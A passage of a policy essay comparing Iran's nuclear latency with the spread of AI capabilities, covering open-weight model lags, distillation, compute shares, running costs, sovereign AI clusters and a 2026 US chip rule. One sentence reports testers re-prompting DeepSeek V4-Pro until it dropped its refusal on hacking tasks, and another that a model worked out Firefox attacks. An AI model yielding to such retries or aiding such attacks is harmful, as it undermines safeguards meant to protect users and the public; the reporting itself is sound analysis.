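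*From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026), a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, estimates that Iran still has at least several hundred advanced centrifuges. That may be enough to enrich uranium for a bomb, because Goldston's estimate of 25 days per bomb was for a single cascade of 175 centrifuges. Iran would first have to recover the uranium, set up the centrifuges and keep both hidden.

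Negotiations have not settled what will happen to the uranium. In June Trump said Iran had agreed to let Americans help dig it out once the war ended, according to Xinhua's *Trump says US, Iran to jointly dig out Iran's buried nuclear material* (2026). In November the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that Trump said indirect talks about the uranium were continuing. That month Iran told the IAEA it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack.

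### Why the threat failed

According to Brewer, Iran arguably met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions for latent deterrence. It could make fissile material, its stakes were high, and it was not clear that its programme was meant for weapons, since Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. If this is right, meeting the three conditions is not enough for latent deterrence to work.

The doubt is about the third condition, which Fuhrmann described in August 2026 as a state's ability to reassure others that it is not bent on arming. Brewer judges this mainly by what Iran's leaders had decided, but reassurance depends on what their enemies believed. By that standard Iran may well have failed, because its enemies knew about the weaponisation research, and Brewer himself says the research made Iran's assurances less convincing.

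The American evidence is mixed on whether Iran's restraint was convincing. In March 2025 US intelligence agencies said that Iran was not building a bomb, but Trump rejected this and said he thought Iran was very close to having one. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a bomb within months or a year.

This defence could make Fuhrmann's theory impossible to refute if every attack counts as proof that reassurance failed. A fair test would need to establish what Israel's leaders believed before they decided to strike.

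Iran's weaponisation research is a plausible reason for the attack, and Brewer considers it a key factor in Israel's decision. But it does not fully explain the timing, because Israel knew about the research by the summer of 2024 and still did not hit the enrichment plants when it bombed Iran that October.

Iran's conventional weakness explains more of the timing. In October 2023, Iran was already within weeks of having enough material for a bomb, and Hezbollah could still fire thousands of rockets at Israel. Over the next twenty months, breakout time changed little, while Iran's ability to retaliate collapsed. But Israel spared the main nuclear sites in October 2024, even though Hezbollah was already badly damaged by then.

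Brewer attributes that restraint mainly to President Biden's opposition. Trump was willing to let Israel attack in June 2025. The difference suggests that American consent mattered a great deal, though Iran had also begun to explore a cruder bomb in the meantime.

Park and Kidron (2026), in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, put most weight on who the adversary is. They argue that Israel stopped Iraq, Syria and Iran because it was willing to accept the consequences of war, while South Korea, which was not, let North Korea get the bomb. In 1994 South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with President Clinton not to bomb the North's nuclear facilities. Fourteen years later he told an American diplomat that he regretted doing so.

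A country's willingness to fight also depends on how much damage it expects. Kim feared that a war would kill countless people and ruin the economy. By 2025, Israel had already weakened Iran's missile forces, air defences and allies. The adversary's willingness to fight and the conventional balance are therefore hard to treat as separate explanations.

The most likely explanation combines these factors. Iran's nuclear progress gave Israel a reason to attack, Iran's weakness made an attack less risky, and Trump removed the main political obstacle. One case cannot show how much each factor mattered, because all three changed at about the same time. It also cannot show whether Iran would have been safer without a nuclear programme.

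The case shows that a very short breakout time is not enough to deter a determined enemy with stronger conventional forces and good intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about Japan or Germany, which have powerful allies and no recent record of weapons research. Brewer said in *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope*, a May 2026 podcast interview from the Texas National Security Review, that he was fairly confident no country would see Iran as a successful model.

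### The debate inside Iran

Some Iranians have concluded that their country should not have stopped short of building a bomb. Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister, said in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s, he would support building one. In September 2025, 71 members of parliament called for nuclear weapons, and Zimmt reports that such calls grew after the 2026 war. Mostafa Najafi, a commentator close to the Revolutionary Guards, who protect the regime, argues that the ability to make a bomb does not provide nuclear deterrence and may invite attack.

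Their opponents doubt that a bomb would help. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior adviser in the Revolutionary Guards, listed ten attacks on nuclear-armed states or their forces. Zimmt answers that a bomb might still deter attacks that threaten a regime's survival, even if it does not stop smaller ones. Other Iranian critics say that a few bombs would achieve little without tests, reliable missiles and a force able to survive a first strike. Abdolrasool Divsallar, a researcher at a United Nations institute, says Iran also lacks the conventional strength to hold off attackers while it assembles its first bomb.

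The war also gave opponents of building a bomb a new argument. In 1987 Mohsen Rezaei, then commander of the Revolutionary Guards, listed nuclear weapons among the things he needed to defeat Iraq. He now says the Strait of Hormuz is worth more than "dozens of atomic bombs". Iran can disrupt the strait at once, without the delay that weakens latent deterrence.

Public statements are an imperfect guide to what Iran will do. Zimmt notes that some officials who argue against a bomb may be hiding a plan to build one, and calls for a bomb could equally be meant to pressure Washington. The change of leadership adds to the uncertainty. Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and Zimmt thinks his son and successor, Mojtaba, may not share his preference for stopping at the threshold.

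Iran's official position had not changed by September 2026, when Rezaei said that the country still rejected nuclear weapons but might leave the NPT, according to Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV (*Iran's nuclear doctrine not changed, but NPT withdrawal possible*, 2026). Pressure for a change grew in November. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for Iran to consider withdrawal and said that the country would have to revise its defence doctrine (Press TV, *Iran's Assembly of Experts*, 2026). Members of parliament were debating both steps (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

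### Dismantle, weaponise or rebuild

In *Dismantle, weaponize, or rebuild* (Azodi, 2026), published in October, Sina Azodi sets out three options for Iran.

| Option | What Iran might gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantle its enrichment plants | Relief from sanctions, trade and foreign reactor fuel | It would depend on foreign promises after decades of investment |
| Build a bomb | Possibly a stronger deterrent | More attacks, and perhaps an arms race with Saudi Arabia |
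| Rebuild latency | A weapons option and something to bargain with | The same strategy failed to prevent two wars |

Azodi considers rebuilding the most likely of the three courses and dismantling the least likely. Iran is already working on a site at Pickaxe Mountain that would be harder to bomb than its old plants. Azodi concedes that rebuilding might not restore deterrence. The aim would be to keep Iran's options open while avoiding the drawbacks of the other two courses.

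This forecast is consistent with Mohammad Ayatollahi Tabaar's view, given in a Carnegie Endowment discussion in May 2026, that Iranians were talking more openly about building a bomb but that it was not an immediate priority. The construction at Pickaxe Mountain does not show whether Iran wants to stop at the threshold again or build a weapon, because it would need a protected enrichment plant for either. In Azodi's version of rebuilding, Iran also accepts strict inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. If Iran rebuilds without those inspections, its enemies will have even less reason than in 2025 to believe that it intends to stop short of a bomb.

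## The case that every advanced economy is close to an AI threshold

Iran spent decades and built thousands of centrifuges to get within two weeks of having the material for a bomb, and its enemies knew where most of the plants were. A rich country that wants a dangerous AI capability may need much less. Data centres have ordinary uses throughout the economy, researchers publish many of their methods, and some companies give away models only months behind the best. Some people conclude that every advanced economy is already in a position like Japan's and will stay there.

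The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Data centres and skilled engineers are ordinary parts of a modern economy.
2. Methods for building AI models spread quickly from the leading companies to others.
3. Anyone can download strong open-weight models.
4. Any advanced economy can therefore reach a given dangerous capability soon after the leaders do, and nobody can move it back afterwards.

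The conclusion applies to a fixed threshold, a level of AI capability that matters regardless of what the leaders can do by the time others reach it. One example is the ability to break into a company's network without human help. The conclusion is much harder to defend for a moving threshold, which rises as the leaders advance.

A country can reach a fixed threshold by training its own model, which takes engineers, data centres and up-to-date methods, or by downloading someone else's, which takes only enough hardware to run it.

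### Data centres and engineers

A country can build a data centre much faster than an enrichment plant. The seven countries that mastered centrifuges took an average of fifteen years to reach a large plant. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the fastest construction so far of a data centre for frontier models at about four months. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, is twelve months. Both figures apply only if the builder can get the chips, which most countries do not have in large numbers.

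Engineers outside the United States and China have also trained large models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks several from the French company Mistral AI and one, Falcon-40B, that an institute in the United Arab Emirates released in May 2023. Falcon-40B scores 104 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). OpenAI's GPT-4, released two months earlier, scores 126. That 22-point gap is large, since only about 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. Falcon-40B is good evidence that a small rich country can assemble the people and machines to train a model, but not that it can train one of the best.

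### How methods spread

Companies learn from their rivals by reading published research, hiring their staff and inferring their methods from public hints. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and several other companies had reasoning models within months of its release. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of them, R1, with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as many. Ford similarly says that the bomb is much easier to build once everyone knows it is possible.

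Distillation lets a follower learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it, and it takes little text. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, according to Epoch AI, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling Claude.

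The results depend heavily on the size of the model being trained. The table shows how R1 and four smaller models distilled from it scored on a mathematics competition and a graduate-level science test.

| Model | Parameters used at a time | Mathematics (AIME) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
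| Distilled model | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model kept most of R1's ability. The smallest kept little, scoring not far above the roughly 25 per cent that guessing would get on the four-option science test.

Distillation has other limits. Distilled models often do better on popular benchmarks than on tasks that need broad knowledge. A follower that wants strong reasoning probably also has to train its model by trial and error, which takes computing power and specialised software. A leader can keep its best model to itself or sell access only to selected customers. Epoch AI concludes that distillation could reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold but probably not tenfold, and many Chinese and open-weight developers face a roughly tenfold disadvantage.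 Copying published methods doesn't close that gap either, partly because leaders can copy followers' methods too.

These limits matter most to a company that wants to overtake the leaders. Even if a follower copied a new method the day it appeared, a training run might take another three months, and the leaders would have made further progress by then. But a country that only wants to reach a fixed threshold would still reach it with a three-month delay.

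### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it looked for the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This is a lenient test, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of simulated reruns of the scores. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average gap is six months.

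Epoch AI compared the best Chinese model with the best American model, whether open or closed. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

The Chinese and open-weight averages cover different periods and use different tests for having caught up, so they don't show that Chinese models are three months further behind than open-weight ones. The two averages also describe many of the same models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. On the stricter test, the open-weight gap is six months, which is close to the Chinese average.

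*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on an index from another testing firm, Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November.

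The lag of open-weight models has not changed much for two years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that they did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from early 2023, until July 2024. They matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release. Since then, the major open-weight models in Raschka's comparison have mostly been two to six months behind at launch. The lag could now grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation may put Chinese models up to nine months behind.

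Lags also differ between skills. Epoch AI's research summary *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Developers can choose comparisons that suit them. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 30 on which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but only 12 on which it beat the stronger Claude Fable 5.

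Hacking tests are probably the most relevant tests of a dangerous capability. In mid-2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short, single-skill tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap for open-weight models in 2025 at six to ten months, so they seem to have been catching up. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

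A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same advances.

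The true gap is probably somewhat longer than these estimates. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Leading companies also do not always release their best models, so comparing only released models leaves out part of their lead.

The open-weight lag extends the argument from China to every advanced economy. A country with no AI company of its own can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and be only as far behind the frontier as that model is. Such a country depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their models. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases and that Meta, once a prominent advocate of open models, was backing away from them. If all foreign companies stopped publishing, countries that rely on downloads would fall further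 behind with each new closed model, but they would keep any dangerous capability that the published models already had.

### Hardware and running costs

A country also needs hardware to run a downloaded model. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best ones from six to twelve months earlier. The lag may be longer in practical use because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

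The strongest open-weight models are much too big for one gaming graphics card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That would fill the memory of more than 40 such cards. A household would struggle to run the model, but a university or a medium-sized company could buy suitable servers.

Running a model of a given ability is also getting cheaper very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Suppose the first model able to search a large company's software for security flaws needs $100,000 of computing to do it. At that rate, the same job would cost:

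- after one year, $100,000 ÷ 13, or about $7,700
- after two years, $7,700 ÷ 13, or about $590

Some actual costs have fallen faster. In January 2025, answering the science questions in the earlier table with 75 per cent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, by about 66 per cent a quarter. Two years later, they fall by about 32 per cent a quarter.

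The rate is uncertain. Estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Nils Lehr, an economist who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, thought part of the fall in prices might come from AI companies selling at a loss.

The 13-fold figure measures the cost of running models, not of training them, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) also points out. It therefore supports the claim that a country with access to a capable model will soon be able to use it on a large scale. It does not show how much cheaper such a model has become to train. Better algorithms also reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of capability, but the rate of that decline has to be estimated separately.

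A low price also doesn't guarantee access. The cheap model in the science example was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which is closed, so OpenAI could refuse to serve a country. Prices for open-weight models are more relevant, and some are very low. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

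### Why nobody can take back a released model

Inspectors can count the centrifuges in an enrichment plant, and other governments can negotiate their removal or bomb them. Libya gave up its centrifuges in a deal, and the United States and Israel destroyed many of Iran's. Neither approach works for an open-weight model, because it is a file and every copy works as well as the original. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, no one knows where all the copies are. A government could promise to delete its own copy, but it could not prove it had not kept another.

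Even Iran's missing uranium is easier to deal with, because inspectors know roughly how much there was and Iran cannot make more by copying it.

AISI points out that once a company publishes a model, it can never again monitor it for misuse or improve its safeguards, which creates an irreversible risk if the model has dangerous capabilities. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but users can often undo this training, and they may not need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

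A published AI model, like knowledge of how to build a bomb, cannot be taken back. But a country that knows how to build a bomb still needs fissile material, while a published model already contains the result of training, the most expensive step. Downloading a model is therefore more like receiving enriched uranium than a bomb design, except that the recipient can copy the model for almost nothing.

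A country can also become latent in this way without deciding to. A country with no AI industry gains a new capability whenever a company in Beijing or Seattle publishes a better model, whereas Japan spent decades building its nuclear industry. This fits Levite and Dalton's narrow definition of latency, capacity that a state accumulates unintentionally, better than most nuclear cases do.

This permanence applies to the model but not to the hardware. A government that wanted to run many thousands of copies would need large data centres, which inspectors could visit and an enemy could bomb. A downloaded model also falls behind the frontier unless someone improves it. So the claim that nobody can move a country back is true of the capabilities of models already published, but not of the country's ability to train better ones.

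### What people conclude about security

Some people who expect dangerous AI to spread by default compare it with cryptography. For decades after the Second World War, the American government largely controlled advanced encryption, because few others could afford the machines or the research. Academics began publishing powerful methods in the 1970s. Once ordinary computers could run them, export controls could not contain them, and by the end of the 1990s the government had mostly given up. On this view, AI will follow the same course, because models are expensive to develop but easy to copy, and better algorithms and chips keep reducing the cost of reaching a given level of capability. The consequences could be much worse, since encryption mainly protects people, whereas an AI model with expert knowledge of biology could help a small group make a weapon.

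One reply is that the leaders will have stronger AI than everyone else and can use it for defence, or even to sabotage dangerous projects abroad. Another is that the United States and China could agree to keep the most dangerous systems to themselves, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. Both replies are based on the premise that dangerous capabilities would spread if governments did little. The two governments would have to reach an agreement before a company published a dangerous model, because afterwards they could restrict only the hardware.

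Epoch AI similarly concludes from its work on gaming cards that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available. This is already happening with hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had worked out how to attack six releases of Firefox from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each working attack cost about $1,000. Users would have been exposed until the update arrived.

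Others think open models help defenders at least as much as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system used to stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated and says the industry should not publish models with dangerous capabilities, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

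They disagree partly about how quickly defenders can use what they have. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. Four to seven months is long enough to fix a browser and send the fix to most users, but probably too short to replace a hospital's old equipment. The lag also helps only defenders with access to the closed models, and governments could widen that access without restricting open models.

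## The case that most countries remain far from the AI frontier

A country that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can use a model about three months behind the best, but it has not learned how to make one. It is like a country that has received enriched uranium but has no enrichment plant. Very few countries have enough compute to train a frontier model, and the rest usually depend on foreign suppliers for it.

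### Who has the compute

Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip from 2022. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts more than 60 giant data centres running or under construction in July 2026. Together they had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. China had three of the 60 largest sites.

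Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which are informative because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker types.

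Other estimates are similar. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the European Union below 5 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 5 per cent for Europe as a whole in 2031.

| Source | What it covers | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of large AI clusters | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| MUFG, February 2026 | Frontier AI compute | 75% | 15% | About 10% |
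| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Europe 2031 | Forecast for 2031 | About 69% | 15% | About 16% |

Countries outside the United States and China therefore share between a tenth and a fifth of the total. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that they had only a marginal role in AI clusters.

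A country's share of compute does not by itself determine how far it lags, however. China has roughly a tenth of the world's compute, yet its best models have trailed American ones by only about seven months. Distillation and published methods partly explain why the gap is so small. The leading American developers also use only a fraction of the world's compute, as Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026. A follower has to match one company's training cluster, which is much easier than matching the whole American stock of compute.

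China has advantages most countries lack, including its own chipmaker, yet it still struggles to obtain enough hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Smuggling has made up some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of the country's total, which implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, a single American supplier, Broadcom, shipped that much compute in the third quarter of 2026.

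### What a frontier training run takes

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Training one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which a university or medium-sized company could afford.

Training Grok 4, a frontier model that the American company xAI released in July 2025, is estimated to have taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost about half a billion dollars. It took 5,000 times as many operations as the lower limit for Our World in Data's list, and more than 100 times as many as the estimate for DeepSeek's R1. Later frontier models have probably taken more. The cost of a training run also excludes earlier failed experiments and the researchers' salaries.

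Few developers outside the United States and China spend on this scale. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, attributes to these two countries nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Even Chinese companies have much less to spend than their American rivals, as Epoch AI estimates that the leading six earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

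A rich government could pay half a billion dollars for a training project, which is less than the price of many warships. It would have more trouble getting tens of thousands of advanced chips into one place, along with people who have run a project of that size before.

### Why efficiency helps leaders as well as followers

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Leaders can use these improvements too, so followers will not necessarily catch up.

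*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) distinguished two effects of reducing the amount of data a model needs. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that a developer with a given amount of data can reach a higher level than before. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) applied the same distinction to compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their example, the developer with the most compute is the first to reach "Capability X". Further efficiency gains later let a developer with a moderate budget reach it too, but by then the first developer has reached a more advanced capability.

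As an invented example, suppose that training a model with Capability X takes 100 units of compute today, and that better algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year. A leader has 100 units, a follower has 10 and a small country has 1, and none of them buys any more. The table shows how much compute each would need to do the same work with today's algorithms. A developer can reach Capability X once its figure reaches 100.

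| Years from now | Leader | Follower | Small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 270 | 27 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 810 | 81 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 2,430 | 243 |

The follower reaches Capability X shortly after the second year and the small country shortly after the fourth, which is the access effect. The performance effect is the growth in the leader's effective compute, which is always ten times the follower's.

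The example assumes that everyone gets new algorithms at the same time. Followers take longer if leaders keep their methods secret, but they may need less compute than the table suggests if they can distil the leaders' models. A tenfold advantage in compute also matters less on tasks where extra compute brings little improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, gets comparable results on several benchmarks. This is good evidence of the access effect, but a few benchmarks cannot show that the two models are equally capable overall.

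### A fixed threshold and a moving one

How close a follower is to the threshold depends on whether the threshold stays still. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models.

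Suppose a follower is seven months behind. The leader's time horizon doubles 7 ÷ 3.6 = 1.94 times in that period, so it grows by a factor of 2^1.94, or about 3.8. The follower can therefore handle tasks about a quarter as long as the leader can. If both keep improving at the same rate, their time horizons would be:

| Months from now | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 7 hours | 20 hours |
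| 7 | 104 hours | 27 hours | 77 hours |
| 14 | 400 hours | 104 hours | 296 hours |

A fixed threshold might be the ability to do a task that takes a skilled person 100 hours, such as a long attack on a company's network. The leader would reach it in about seven months and the follower in about fourteen, so the follower's lag would give other countries only about seven months to prepare.

A moving threshold might be set at half the leader's time horizon. If the follower stayed seven months behind, improving as fast as the leader, it would never reach the threshold, because that would require cutting its lag to 3.6 months. The gap between their time horizons, measured in hours, would also keep growing. It would therefore be accurate to describe the follower either as holding steady at seven months behind or as falling further behind every month.

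The calculation combines two measures that may not be compatible. The seven-month lag is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models on an index of many benchmarks, while the doubling time comes from METR's tasks. If Chinese models are further behind on long tasks than on ordinary benchmarks, the true ratio is smaller than a quarter. The ratio is also sensitive to the lag, since a follower nine months behind would handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the leader's.

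Models can also sometimes complete tasks longer than their time horizon. A model with a horizon of seven hours sometimes completes a 27-hour task, but much less than half the time. An occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can easily try many times.

### Sovereign AI as a hedge

Many governments are paying for "sovereign AI", meaning their own data centres, models and skilled staff. This resembles nuclear hedging, because the government deliberately acquires a capacity it may need later. The purpose usually differs, though, because most sovereign AI programmes are meant to help the economy and to protect the country if a foreign company or government cuts off its access to AI.

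Public clusters are small by the standards of the leading companies, but they could train models that were near the frontier quite recently. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of about the same power as an H100. Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128, and Germany's Jupiter has about 24,000. An H100 running at a realistic 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If a government gave a whole cluster to one project for 90 days, it could perform roughly:

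| Cluster | Operations in 90 days | Compared with DeepSeek-R1 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (Britain) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4 times as many | 3% |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 times as many | 4% |
| Jupiter (Germany) | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 19 times as many | 15% |

Any of the three could therefore supply more compute than DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1, which was one of the world's strongest models in January 2025. None could supply as much as Grok 4 used in a reasonable time. In practice, less compute would be available because scientists in many other fields share the clusters, and a team without DeepSeek's experience would waste some of what it got.

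A programme of this size gives a country trained engineers, models suited to its own language and laws, and somewhere to run open-weight models if foreign companies stop serving it. It is a reasonable hedge against losing access to AI altogether, but it does little to protect the country from falling behind the frontier.

Larger projects exist, but private or foreign companies will control much of their capacity. In October 2025 Nvidia announced it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. The United Arab Emirates plans a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts, nearly a quarter of the 21 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for all of Europe in 2031. American companies are due to operate the campus's data centres.

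A data centre on a country's soil does not necessarily serve that country's government. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where AI companies have their headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities happens in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are on Vietnamese territory. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither kind of connection establishes government control by itself. A government might seize a foreign company's data centre in an emergency, much as a host country could seize a nuclear plant under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. But it would then have to run the site without the owner's staff, software or spare parts.

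Even the United States depends on a foreign supplier for AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. No country that buys its AI chips from Nvidia has the kind of independence that URENCO's owners have with uranium, which they enrich with their own centrifuges.

Countries could get closer to the frontier by pooling their resources. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. A shared cluster could be big enough to train a frontier model, but each member would depend on the others as well as on the chip suppliers.

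### The American rule of November 2026

China's experience in late 2026 suggests how quickly a supplier can worsen a follower's position. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. But American officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could therefore legally rent them in, for example, a Malaysian data centre.

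A new rule took effect on 19 November. In a press release, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main terms:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
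- Compute is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800 on this scale, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them.
- Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between linked sites.
- The rule also covers chips whose owner starts renting them to such companies after the original sale.

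The limit is about a seventh of the size of Isambard-AI, which is itself far too small to train a frontier model.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for customers owned by American companies. Brazil enriches its own uranium, but most Brazilian buyers now need a US government licence to get advanced American AI chips. A country can be fairly close to a nuclear weapon and still depend on a foreign government for AI.

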